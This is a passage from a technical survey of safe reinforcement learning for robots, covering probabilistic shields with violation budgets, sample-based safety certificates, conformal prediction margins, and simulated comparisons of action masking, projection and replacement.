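The aisle problem disappears if the policy must declare in advance how it will divide the risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds a "safety level" to the robot's state, which is the probability of violation it is still allowed. Before the robot enters an aisle, the policy assigns a level to each possible outcome. It may assign 20% to the north aisle and 0% to the south, or the reverse, because either choice averages 10%, but not 20% to both. Every safe policy can make a suitable declaration. This doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues' theorem, since their shields receive no such declaration.

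The 2025 method works when the transition probabilities are known. In simulated tasks with limits between 0.1% and 5%, the shielded policies stayed within the limit throughout training. They also outperformed two standard algorithms that learn to respect constraints without a shield. The largest model had more than 100,000 states.

*ProSh* (2025) attaches a similar budget to each state but does not need a known model. Its budget limits expected discounted cost, so later violations count less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation after 100 steps counts 37% as much as an immediate one. Limiting this cost is therefore not the same as limiting the probability of a violation.

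In 2026, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extended the 2025 shield to robust Markov decision processes. In these models, each state s and action a has a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible probability distributions over the next state. The guarantee must hold even if an adversary picks the worst member of the set at every step. The interval models of Huynh and colleagues are a special case of robust Markov decision processes.

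As in the deletion algorithm, each state s here includes the state of the automaton that checks the formula. The shield then has three ingredients:

- **A bound on future risk.** The number β(s) is an upper bound on the probability of a violation from state s if the robot acts as safely as possible and the adversary does its worst. It is 1 in states where the violation has already happened. Elsewhere, it must be at least as large as the worst-case average of β over the next states for some action.
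- **A budget in memory.** The violation budget y starts at the limit p. With each action a, the policy also chooses a budget v(s′) for every possible next state s′. It must be at least β(s′) and at most 1. When the robot arrives in s′, v(s′) becomes the new budget.
- **A condition on each choice.** The worst-case average of the next budgets must not exceed the current one:

E₍ₐ,ᵥ₎ [ max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′)·v(s′) ] ≤ y

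The sum runs over all next states s′, and E averages over the policy's own random choice of a and v.

At the five crossings, the probabilities are known and β is zero until a violation happens, because the robot can always take the remaining detours. For the first shortcut, the condition is 0.04·1 + 0.96·v ≤ 0.10, so the next budget v can be at most 0.0625.

| Crossing | Budget on arrival | Choice | Budget afterwards, without a violation |
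|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | Shortcut | 6.25% |
| 2 | 6.25% | Shortcut | 2.34% |
| 3 | 2.34% | Shortcut with probability 0.59 | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | Detour | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | Detour | 0% |

Taking the shortcut at the third crossing with certainty would require a budget of at least 4%. With 2.34%, the robot can take it with probability 0.0234/0.04, or about 0.59, the same number as before. The total risk is then exactly 10%. Other policies also comply, such as saving the budget for the last three crossings or taking each of the five shortcuts with probability 0.52.

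The budget can also grow if the policy moves it from one outcome to another. Suppose the detour at the third crossing is congested half the time, and the robot can detect this only on arrival. With 2.34% left after the second crossing, the policy can assign 4.69% to the congested case and none to the uncongested case. The robot can then take the shortcut whenever the detour is congested.

### What the theorems guarantee

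Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that complies with the shield, including policies that use randomness or remember the past, satisfies the specification under all transition probabilities in the model. This holds because the expected budget starts at p and never rises, even in the worst case. Since the budget is at least 1 after a violation, the probability of a violation cannot exceed p.

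Their optimality theorem compares the shielded policies with all policies that are safe under every probability distribution in the model. For each safe policy, there is a compliant policy whose return is almost as high. With rewards between −Z and Z and a discount factor γ, the difference is at most

2Zε/(1 − γ), where ε = e/(e + p − β(start))

and e is the largest error in β. If β is exact, nothing is lost. With an error of 0.001, a gap of 0.05 between p and β(start), rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is at most 0.39, while the highest possible return is 10.

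The theorem assumes that β(start) is below the limit. The shield may use a simplified finite model that leaves out whatever doesn't affect safety, but the optimality result holds only if the model's history determines everything left out. A shield for Pac-Man can ignore the coins because the player's path determines which coins are left. A warehouse shield that ignores randomly arriving orders would fail this condition. It would still be safe, but the theorem would no longer guarantee that some compliant policy performs nearly as well as the best safe policy.

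### Probabilities estimated from samples

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the shield can use estimates with error margins. For each state and action, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample the next state repeatedly and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for each transition probability. A Clopper-Pearson interval is a standard confidence interval for an unknown probability, based on how often an event occurred in a given number of trials. The intervals define the sets 𝒫(s, a).

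Suppose the five shortcuts are identical, so one estimate covers all five. The table shows what the shield permits at 95% confidence if 4% of the samples are violations.

| Samples | Interval for the risk of a shortcut | Shortcuts the robot may take |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1% to 9.9% | One |
| 1,000 | 2.9% to 5.4% | One, and a second with probability 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% to 4.4% | Two, and a third with probability of about 0.35 |
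| Risk known exactly | 4% | Two, and a third with probability 0.59 |

A shield that used the point estimate of 4% would always permit the choices in the last row. If the true risk were 6%, which is consistent with four violations in 100 samples, the total probability of a violation would be 14.7%. The robust shield would permit one shortcut and keep that probability near 6%.

With 95% confidence, the sets contain the true probabilities, and if they do, the risk of a violation is at most p. If p is 10%, the overall probability of a violation, calculated before sampling, is therefore at most 14.5%. In a larger model, all the intervals must be correct at once. For 1,000 transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval can have an error probability of only 0.005%, which makes the intervals wider.

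Samples alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible, because it may not have happened yet. The designer must either know which transitions exist or assume that each one has at least some minimum probability. With that assumption, enough samples can show, at a chosen confidence level, that no transition is missing.

The samples are of single transitions rather than whole trajectories of a finished policy, so the designer doesn't need new samples when training changes the policy. But the sampling has to include dangerous actions too. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues draw the samples in a simulator, and their guarantee holds for a real robot only if the simulator's safety-relevant probabilities are correct.

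The paper also bounds how much return the robot loses because of the estimates, and this bound shrinks to zero as the estimates and β become exact. For undiscounted returns, the bound depends on how long a run can take to reach a violation or permanent safety. The paper's general limit on that time grows exponentially with the number of states, so it doesn't help much in choosing a sample size.

### Experiments with estimated probabilities

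Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on six simulated tasks.

| Task | Rule | Required probability | States in the shield's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Use the fast mode at most 50 times in 100 steps | 50% | 1,040 |
| Media streaming, variant | Never let a danger level exceed 20 | 50% | 2,222 |
| Grid with bombs | Never enter a cell with a bomb | 50% | 225 |
| Grid with bombs, variant | After a bomb, reach a medic within 10 steps and stay for one more | 99% | 4,950 |
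| Pac-Man | Never meet the ghost | 95% | 4,624 |
| Pac-Man with random slips | Never meet the ghost | 50% | 4,624 |

They took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action and trained the policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They compared two versions of the robust shield, with known and unknown sets of possible transitions, against the 2025 shield, which received either the true probabilities or point estimates from the samples.

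The paper plots violation rates and returns but does not tabulate them. The robust shields met the required probability in every task where the program could build them, but with few samples it sometimes could not. In Pac-Man with random slips, for example, the sets were so large with few samples that no policy could meet the requirement in the worst case. With somewhat more samples, the shields were safe but lowered the return. With many samples, the return came close to that of the shield that used the true probabilities.

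Shields based on point estimates often earned high returns but frequently failed to meet the required probability at small and moderate sample sizes, as happened in Pac-Man.

These tests are too small to confirm the stricter limits on their own. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues measured compliance in 15 episodes for each configuration and averaged the results over three training runs. Even if all 45 episodes were free of violations, the true violation rate could be as high as 6.4% at 95% confidence, which is above the limits of 5% in Pac-Man and 1% in the variant of the bomb task. The evidence for safety at these limits therefore comes from the theorem. The failures of the point-estimate shields do show that the error margins matter in practice.

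The implementation is also more restrictive than the shield in the theorems. The policy chooses a mixture of at most two actions, but a fixed rule divides the budget by adding the same margin to β for every next state. At the third crossing, the congested and uncongested cases would each receive 2.34%, so the robot could take the shortcut only 59% of the time when the detour is congested. This rule keeps the safety guarantee, but the optimality theorem does not apply to policies that have to follow it. A policy that learned to divide the budget itself might obtain more reward with the same samples.

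## Certificates obtained by sampling a robot's behaviour

The envelopes described so far require a model that a program can analyse, even if its transition probabilities are estimates. An engineer who has only a simulator, or only the robot itself, can instead run the complete system many times and count how often it breaks the rule. Such tests work for any controller and any STL formula that a program can check on a recorded run. They support statements such as "at least 95% of runs comply", with a stated confidence.

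### A tested controller and a range of deviations

Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, use such tests to build an action envelope around an existing controller. They assume that the controller already obeys the rule, though it may be slow. In each state, the envelope contains the controller's own output plus any deviation from a fixed range, the expansion set. If the controller outputs a speed of 0.200 m/s and the expansion set allows deviations of up to 0.002 m/s, the policy may choose any speed from 0.198 to 0.202 m/s. The method has three steps:

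1. Test the controller while adding a random deviation at every time step, with all deviations in the expansion set equally likely.
2. Train a policy to choose the deviations itself, with a reward that covers only performance.
3. Test the trained policy, now without random deviations.

The program also searches for a large expansion set during step 1, because a larger set gives the policy more room to improve. It starts with a small set, enlarges it by fixed amounts until a test run breaks the rule, and keeps the last set that passed.

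### How many runs a certificate needs

Suppose a robot breaks the rule in more than a fraction ε of its runs. If the runs are independent, the probability that N of them in a row comply is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. An engineer who sees N compliant runs can therefore state that the violation rate is at most ε with confidence

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

If none of N independent runs breaks the rule, the confidence that the policy breaks it with probability at most ε is 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. For 50 runs and ε = 0.05, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92.3%. Solving for N gives the number of runs needed to reach a chosen confidence.

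| Compliance rate to be shown | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Higher confidence is cheap, but a tenfold reduction in the violation rate takes about ten times as many runs.

The same formula applies to the robustness value. Each run has probability ε of being among the worst fraction ε of all possible runs. At least one of N runs is among them with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, and in that case at least a fraction 1 − ε of future runs will score no lower than the worst run in the test. *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2022) derives this from scenario optimisation, which replaces a requirement for all possible cases with the same requirement for N sampled cases.

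If some runs fail, the engineer can still obtain a certificate, but a weaker one. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, give the confidence after k violations in N runs as

1 − Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. A single violation in 50 runs lowers the confidence in 95% compliance from 92.3% to 72.1%.

The number of state variables does not appear in these formulas. A grid for reachability analysis grows 30-fold when a vehicle gains another state variable, but 299 compliant runs support the same statement with or without it. However, the statement is only about an average over the starting states in the test, so a robot that always fails in one corner of the warehouse can still have a compliance rate of 95% if few runs start there.

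### An evasion task

Krasowski and colleagues tested the method on a mobile robot that drives to a goal while one obstacle moves without reacting to it. The rule applies whenever the obstacle is ahead and the two would come within 0.4 metres of each other in the next second if both kept their speed and heading. The robot must then turn left or right, depending on the obstacle's position and heading, until the robot faces at right angles to its direct route. It may turn no faster than 1.5 radians per second. Once it faces the right way, it may drive on, but it may not turn back faster than 0.01 radians per second. They chose this rule because methods that only keep robots apart, such as control barrier functions, cannot easily enforce a particular manoeuvre. Ships, for example, must avoid each other in prescribed ways so that others can predict their movements.

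The search for an expansion set began with deviations of up to 0.0002 m/s in speed and 0.005 radians per second in turning rate, and ended with 0.002 m/s and 0.01 radians per second. The rule's tolerance is also 0.01 radians per second. The search probably stopped there because the next larger set would have allowed 0.015 radians per second, enough to break the rule whenever the robot was holding its heading.

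The policy was trained with PPO for one million steps, and the training was repeated with five random seeds. The reward at each step measured how much more progress the robot made toward the goal than it would have with the unmodified controller. The total reward per episode rose above zero after about 50,000 steps.

| Controller | Lowest value in 50 runs | Mean of 200 runs | Standard deviation |
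|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with random deviations | 0.276 | not reported | not reported |
| Original, without deviations | 0.276 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Trained policy | 0.221 | 0.78 | 0.32 |

None of the 50-run tests contained a violation, so each gives 92.3% confidence of at least 95% compliance. The histograms of 200 runs have similar shapes, but the trained policy's is shifted slightly towards higher values. The difference between the means is 0.02, less than its standard error of about 0.03, so these runs alone do not show that the trained policy performs better.

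The robustness value in this experiment is −1 if the robot breaks the rule. Otherwise, it is the fraction of the distance to the goal covered plus the fraction of the 300-step time limit left unused. A robot that barely complies but arrives quickly therefore scores higher than one that evades by a wide margin but runs out of time. Because the value is not a safety margin, the drop in its minimum from 0.276 to 0.221 does not mean that the robot came closer to breaking the rule. Fainekos and Pappas's theorem also does not apply, so a value of 0.221 does not show how large a measurement error could be without changing the verdict.

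Krasowski and colleagues also ran both controllers on the Robotarium, a laboratory with small mobile robots that researchers can use remotely. The software was fast enough without any optimisation because it only evaluates the original controller and the network, and never predicts the consequences of an action. The published example runs of the trained policy scored 0.114 and 1.62, and those of the original controller scored 0.089 and 1.21. Low scores mostly occurred when a robot had to evade and ran out of time before reaching the goal. The paper does not give the number of trials, so these results do not support a bound on the physical robot's violation rate.

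### Random deviations and chosen ones

The proof for a safe set W covers every way of choosing actions inside the envelope, while a test with random deviations covers only random choices. Random deviations to the left and right largely cancel out, but a trained policy can push in the same direction for the whole run. In the evasion task, the policy's actions moved towards the edge of the expansion set during training, as one would expect from a reward for progress if the set is small.

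A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the deviation in turning rate can be at most e and the original controller does not correct the robot's course. After N steps of length Δt, a constant push at the limit has changed the heading by N·e·Δt. A uniform random deviation between −e and e has a standard deviation of e/√3, so N independent ones change the heading with a standard deviation of √N·e·Δt/√3. The ratio of the two is

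N / (√N/√3) = √(3N)

For 300 steps, the ratio is 30. With the limit of 0.01 radians per second and the paper's time step of 0.033 seconds, the constant push turns the robot by 5.7 degrees, while the random deviations add up to a turn with a standard deviation of 0.19 degrees. Over a path one metre long, the constant push moves the robot about 5 centimetres to the side, and the random deviations typically move it about 2 millimetres. The real controller would correct some of this drift because it reacts to the robot's position. The probability that 300 random deviations all point to the left is 1 in 2³⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁹⁰, so no feasible number of random tests would include such a run.

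Krasowski and colleagues therefore require a separate test of the trained policy, and its guarantee comes only from that test. The test with random deviations makes it more plausible that the trained policy will pass, but it does not limit the number of violations during training. The random-deviation test predicted the final result well in the evasion task, where the policy could change the turning rate by less than 1% of the permitted maximum.

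### Testing until a policy passes

If a trained policy fails its test, an engineer will adjust the training and try again. Every new attempt gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass by luck. A policy that breaks the rule in 5% of runs has a 7.7% chance of passing a 50-run test. If every attempt produces such a policy, the chance that at least one passes grows quickly with the number of attempts.

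| Attempts | Chance that at least one passes | Actual confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 92.3% |
| 5 | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 55% | 45% |
| 20 | 80% | 20% |

These numbers assume new test runs for every attempt. Reusing the same 50 starting positions could be worse, because the engineer may end up with a policy that works from exactly those positions, and the formula then gives no bound.

Enlarging the expansion set does not weaken the confidence if the sizes are fixed in advance, each test uses new runs, and the search ends at the first failure. The program can accept an unsafe set only if the smallest unsafe set in the sequence passes its test, which has a probability of at most 7.7% regardless of how many safe sets came before it. The same argument applies to a series of retrained policies that ends at the first failure. The confidence falls if the engineer continues after a failure,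 for example by trying another random seed or the smaller initial set that the published algorithm advises when the first one fails.

One remedy is to use the earlier tests only to choose a policy, then freeze that policy and test it once with new runs. The stated confidence is correct for this last test, but only if the engineer accepts a failure as final.

The alternative is to plan for several tests and divide the permitted error probability among them. To keep an overall confidence of 92.3% over ten tests, each test needs 95 runs instead of 50. For a hundred tests, each needs 140. If the number of tests is unknown, the engineer can allow half the error probability for the first test, a quarter for the second, and so on. The first test then needs 64 runs, and each later one needs about 14 more than the one before. The correction adds relatively few runs because the chance of a lucky pass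 shrinks exponentially with the number of runs.

### A limit on how much a policy may change

When a robot trains in the real world, unsafe intermediate policies can cause damage, so testing only after training is too late. Cloete and colleagues therefore bound the violation rate of a new policy before it runs. The bound requires that the old and new policies are both stochastic and that, in every state, the new policy's probability of each action is at most α times the old policy's.

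The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of the robot's actions and of the environment's responses to them. The responses follow the same probabilities under both policies, so over T steps no run can become more than αᵀ times as likely. Adding up all the runs that break the rule gives

ε(new) ≤ ε(old)·αᵀ

This bound requires no model of the environment and covers every policy that stays within the ratio. The exponent makes the bound very strict for long runs. If the violation rate may rise from 5% to at most 10% over the 300 steps of the evasion task, α can be at most 1.0023. A policy that starts from uniform random deviations would have to spread its choices over at least 99.8% of the expansion set, so it could not concentrate on the edge. Krasowski and colleagues' trained policy always chooses the same action in the same state, so no finite α covers it.

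Cloete and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazard. They kept T down to 21 by making each decision last ten times as long as usual and shortening the time limit. From about 10,000 runs of the old policy, they derived a violation limit of 0.9%, with a one-in-ten-million chance of error. They then trained new policies to reach the goal faster. At every time step, in both training and testing, a small optimisation replaced the policy's proposed distribution of actions with the closest one that respected the ratio.

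| α | Guaranteed limit on the violation rate | Mean steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 14.0 |
| 1.12 | 10% | 13.7 |
| 100 | none | 12.0 |

The guaranteed limit reaches 100% at an α of about 1.25 and so becomes useless. But tests of the new policies with 1,000 runs each supported a limit of about 2.5% throughout this range, and even at α = 100, so testing the finished policy was far more informative than the bound. When Cloete and colleagues instead trained a policy without regard to the hazard and applied the ratio only afterwards, its violation rate rose sharply at large α, and at α = 100 its average path led through the hazard.

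### Margins from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction calculates a safety margin from a predictor's past errors. Suppose a robot predicts a pedestrian's path, and engineers record the largest error in each of N calibration runs. For a permitted failure rate p, the margin is the k-th smallest of these errors, where k is (N + 1)(1 − p), rounded up. With 99 runs and a failure rate of 10%, this is the 90th smallest. The error in the next run is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the margin.

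The argument works for any predictor, however bad, but it requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that the next run could just as well have been one of the calibration runs. Changing the policy usually violates this condition.

For an STL formula, engineers can calibrate a margin for the error in the predicted robustness. If the prediction for the current run is 0.5 and the margin is 0.3, the actual robustness will be at least 0.2 with the chosen probability. In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extend such guarantees to robots that behave differently from the simulator used for calibration. The engineer has to specify how much the distributions of runs in the simulator and on the robot can differ. One measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities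 they give any event. If it is at most 0.05, an event with a probability of 95% in the simulator has a probability of at least 90% on the robot.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this distance is often not known exactly. For Krasowski and colleagues' method, it is 1, the largest possible value, because a policy without randomness produces runs that have a probability of zero under continuous random deviations. The earlier test therefore provides no bound for the trained policy.

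Engineers who have some data from the deployed robot can estimate how much more or less likely each calibration run is in deployment, and weight it accordingly. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this weighting to a program that learns STL formulas from recorded behaviour.

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) adds a conformal margin to a shield. A PPO policy controls the throttle of a simulated F-16, and the formula requires the aircraft to stay close to a commanded airspeed during the last seconds of each run. The shield predicts the airspeed a few steps ahead, adds the margin, and looks for a throttle setting that satisfies the formula even in the worst case within the margin. The hardest scenario combined altered aerodynamics, a throttle limit, noise,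 delays and a sudden change in the commanded speed. In that scenario, 12 of 20 runs satisfied the formula without a shield, 15 with a shield that only limits how fast the throttle can change, and 19 with the conformal shield.

The improvement over the unshielded policy is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.02), but the difference between the two shields could be (p = 0.18). Nineteen successes in 20 runs show only that the compliance rate is at least 78%, at 95% confidence. The conformal theorem does not cover these tests, because Beirami and Islam calibrated the margin without disturbances. They also chose a margin that the error in each one-step prediction may exceed 30% of the time.

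### When people react to the new policy

People may behave differently around a robot when its policy changes, even if its hardware and surroundings stay the same. For example, a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car may wait for a faster one. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by limiting how much each update can change the policy.

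The car keeps a minimum distance from a tube of radius r around the pedestrian's predicted path. In each round, the researchers run the current policy many times and calibrate a new radius q, which is correct for this policy. To make it valid for the next policy as well, they add the largest shift in the pedestrian's path that the update could cause:

r(next) ≥ q + β·‖π(next) − π(current)‖

Here ‖π(next) − π(current)‖ is the largest change in the car's control inputs at any time step, and β is the largest possible shift of the pedestrian's path per unit of that change. The next radius depends on the next policy, which itself depends on the next radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues resolve this circularity by introducing a number κ, the most the pedestrian's path can shift in response to the car per metre of change in the radius. If κ is below 1 and q is smaller than the current radius r,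 the next radius is (q + κ·r)/(1 + κ).

In a simulation where one quadcopter flew among five others, κ was 0.6 and the initial radius was a very cautious 8 metres. Calibration gave a q of about 1.31 metres, but the next radius was (1.31 + 0.6·8)/1.6, or 3.82 metres. By the fifth update, the radius had fallen to about 1 metre, and the quadcopter could fly more directly.

The correction was essential in a simulation with a car and a pedestrian. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues wanted the pedestrian to stay inside the tube in at least 90% of runs, and their method met this target in every round. The share dropped to nearly zero when they kept the calibration from the first round or from a pedestrian who ignored the car. It dropped as low in the early rounds when they recalibrated each time but left out the correction for the next update. With the quadcopters, every method avoided all collisions,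 because the other quadcopters had also learned to stay out of the way.

β has to come from known limits on how strongly people react. Engineers can estimate it from data instead, but then the guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate. The proof that the radius settles also requires κ to be below 1/3. The quadcopters did not meet this condition, although their radius did settle.

Repeated calibration lowers the joint confidence, just as repeated testing does. Each round in these simulations had a 5% chance of an unlucky calibration. Over 20 rounds, these chances add up to 100%, so the sum gives no guarantee that all the rounds are safe. Allowing only a 0.25% chance per round would give 95% confidence in all 20 rounds together. With the car simulation's 1,000 runs per round, q would then be the 955th smallest error instead of the 939th, so the tube would be only slightly wider.

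### Letting the data set the limit

Cloete and colleagues' bound uses a ratio α fixed in advance for the worst case. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses data from a safe policy to determine how large the ratio can be. Suppose a robot with a safe policy takes a sharp turn in 100 of 1,000 runs, and breaks the rule in five of those runs and no others. If a faster policy would take the sharp turn in 40% of runs, each run with a sharp turn counts four times, so the estimated violation rate rises from 0.5% to 2%.

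If an estimated violation rate of 2% is too high, the program caps the ratio. With a cap of 2, the sharp turn gets a weight of 0.2 and the gentle turn keeps its weight of 0.6. The program then rescales the weights to sum to 1, so the robot takes the sharp turn in 25% of runs and the estimated violation rate falls to 1.25%.

Prinster and colleagues start near the safe policy, raise the cap step by step and stop as soon as the estimated risk exceeds the limit. This avoids the bias that would come from estimating the risk for many caps and choosing the largest that looks safe, which would favour caps whose risk is underestimated. They also add a penalty for the unknown outcome of the next run. These steps do not give an exact guarantee because all the estimates use the same data, so their theorem adds a term to the permitted risk that grows with how much the cap would change if one calibration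 sample were different.

The theorem assumes exact weights for the calibration data, but exact weights take too long to compute, so the program approximates them. The guarantee holds on average over situations and calibration data, and a particular situation may be much riskier than the average.

In one experiment by Prinster and colleagues, a language model proposed sequences for a synthetic problem modelled on the design of biological molecules. Without a cap, optimisation soon drove the share of infeasible proposals above 80%. A cap kept the share near the chosen limit, and moderate limits led to slightly better solutions because the model wasted fewer attempts. Prinster and colleagues did not test the method on moving robots, where it would be harder to apply because the ratio for a whole run is the product of the ratios at every step and can become extremely large or small over 300 steps.

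## Simulation comparisons of ways to enforce action limits

An envelope determines which actions are allowed, but not what the robot does when its policy outputs a forbidden one. Masking, projection and replacement all keep the robot inside the envelope, so the same safety proof covers all three. But they affect learning differently, and policies with identical envelopes have earned very different rewards in simulation.

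### What happens to a forbidden action

The robot in the earlier example is 4.2 metres from a closed crossing and moving at 4 m/s. Its acceleration can range from −2 to 2 m/s², but the envelope allows only −2 to −1 m/s².

| Policy's output | Executed with masking | Executed with projection | Executed with replacement by full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.6 | −1.9 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| −0.8 | −1.7 | −1 | −2 |
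| 0 | −1.5 | −1 | −2 |
| 1.2 | −1.2 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If the robot has a finite list of actions, masking sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scales up the others. A policy that would choose speeds 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50% chooses speeds 1 and 2 with probabilities of 40% and 60% once speed 3 is forbidden. For continuous actions, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski et al.) proposes the method in the table, which shrinks the whole output range linearly onto the allowed interval. Masking requires the complete set of allowed actions in every state, which can take a long time to compute.

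Projection executes the nearest allowed action, so every output from −1 to 2 becomes −1. If the outputs were spread evenly over the whole range, three quarters of them would become −1. That action is at the edge of the envelope, and Krasowski and colleagues found that a few projections in a row often left the robot with very few allowed actions. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the projection without a solution, so projection needs a backup.

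Replacement, the simplest method, executes either a fallback controller's output or a random allowed action. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that neither choice accounts for which allowed action would best serve the task.

### What the learning algorithm records

After each step, a learning algorithm records the state, the action, the reward and the next state. If the safeguard has changed the action, the designer must decide whether to record the policy's proposal or the executed action.

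Recording the proposal treats the safeguard as part of the environment. The data then match the policy's own choices, but with projection many proposals have identical results. Suppose braking at 1.5 m/s² would be best in the example. Many algorithms train a critic, a network that estimates the return of each action, and adjust the policy to increase this estimate. An accurate critic gives outputs of −0.5, 0 and 2 the same value, because the robot brakes at 1 m/s² in all three cases. The estimate is flat there, so it gives no direction for improving the policy. If the policy's outputs vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, only about one in 2,300 is below −1, where the robot brakes harder and gets a higher return.

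In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this effect action aliasing. They point out that it may affect an inaccurate critic less, because the critic's estimate is not perfectly flat. Replacement also gives all forbidden proposals the same value. Rescaling avoids the problem because different outputs always lead to different actions.

Recording the executed action gives the algorithm correct data about the environment, but the policy might almost never have chosen that action. This matters for PPO, which assumes that its data come from the current policy, and matters less for algorithms such as TD3, which can learn from stored actions of any origin. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), recommends training the critic on the executed action. But according to *RECREG*, an earlier method called Recovery RL records the proposed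 action as if the robot had executed it.

Penalising forbidden proposals can restore the missing direction. If the penalty is w times the squared distance between the proposal and the executed action, the penalty in the example is 9w for an output of 2 and w for an output of 0, so the policy learns to move towards the allowed range. However, the policy then maximises the reward minus the penalties, and a large w can make it too cautious.

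When a mask restricts a finite list of actions, Q-learning algorithms such as DQN must also apply the mask in their updates. These algorithms estimate an action's value partly from the value of the best action in the next state. If forbidden actions are included in that choice, the estimate will include rewards that the robot cannot collect.

### One envelope, several algorithms

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. For every method, the rule was to stay in the same control-invariant set. They used TD3, soft actor-critic, DQN and two versions of PPO, with continuous and discrete actions, and trained each configuration with ten random seeds. None of the safeguarded policies broke the rule.

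The table shows the mean reward of the finished quadrotor policies over 30 test episodes, where values closer to zero are better. The algorithms recorded the actions the policy proposed. The percentages are the share of steps in which the safeguard changed the action. Masking has no comparable figure.

| Method | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
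| Replacement, random action | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) |
| Replacement, fallback controller | −0.27 (27%) | −0.34 (41%) | −0.26 (5%) |
| Projection | −0.31 (47%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 (26%) |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Without a safeguard, the violation rate was 94% for continuous PPO and 95% for TD3, but rounded to zero for discrete PPO. Krasowski and colleagues concluded that replacement worked best on average over the five algorithms. But results varied widely by algorithm, and masking was the best method with TD3 but the worst safeguard with continuous PPO. Many of the differences are also no larger than the standard deviations, which were between 0.06 and 0.11 for the safeguarded versions of continuous PPO.

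The choice of what to record had a clearer effect. These are the results for replacement with random actions:

| Recorded data | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) |
| Proposal, with a penalty | −0.28 (10%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.21 (13%) |
| Executed action | −0.43 (86%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.18 (7%) |

When PPO learned from executed actions, the trained policies proposed forbidden actions in more than 80% of steps. TD3 was hardly affected. The textbook's advice to learn from executed actions therefore suits algorithms like TD3 but not PPO.

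### Masks for shapes other than boxes

The rescaling of Krasowski and colleagues requires the allowed actions to form a box with the same centre as the full range. This is often too restrictive for a quadrotor, where the two thrusts jointly determine how it climbs and turns. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, developed three masks for other convex sets, which are sets without gaps or dents:

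- The ray mask pulls each output towards the centre of the allowed set, by just enough to fit the full range into the set.
- The generator mask describes the set as a sum of line segments, and the policy chooses a position on each segment.
- The distributional mask cuts off the policy's probability distribution outside the set and samples from what is left.

The experiments compared the masks with random replacement and ordinary PPO on four simulated tasks, with ten seeds each. In the navigation task, an obstacle always blocked the direct path to the goal. Two tasks involved stabilising quadrotors, and in the fourth, a two-legged walker had to keep the combined power of its joints below a limit. The table shows the mean returns of the trained policies.

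| Method | Navigation | Quadrotor, 2D | Quadrotor, 3D | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1.2 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not tested |

Masks clearly outperformed replacement in navigation and walking but not in the quadrotor tasks. The walker comparison with ordinary PPO is unfair in one respect, because an episode ended as soon as an action exceeded the power limit. More than 92% of the full action range exceeds that limit, so ordinary PPO rarely got far enough to learn to walk.

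The distributional mask is too slow for larger robots. On the walker, the generator mask took 1.6 times as long as ordinary PPO, replacement 2.5 times and the ray mask 2.7 times. The distributional mask took about 170 times as long, so Stolz and colleagues left it out.

### Projection in the environment or in the policy

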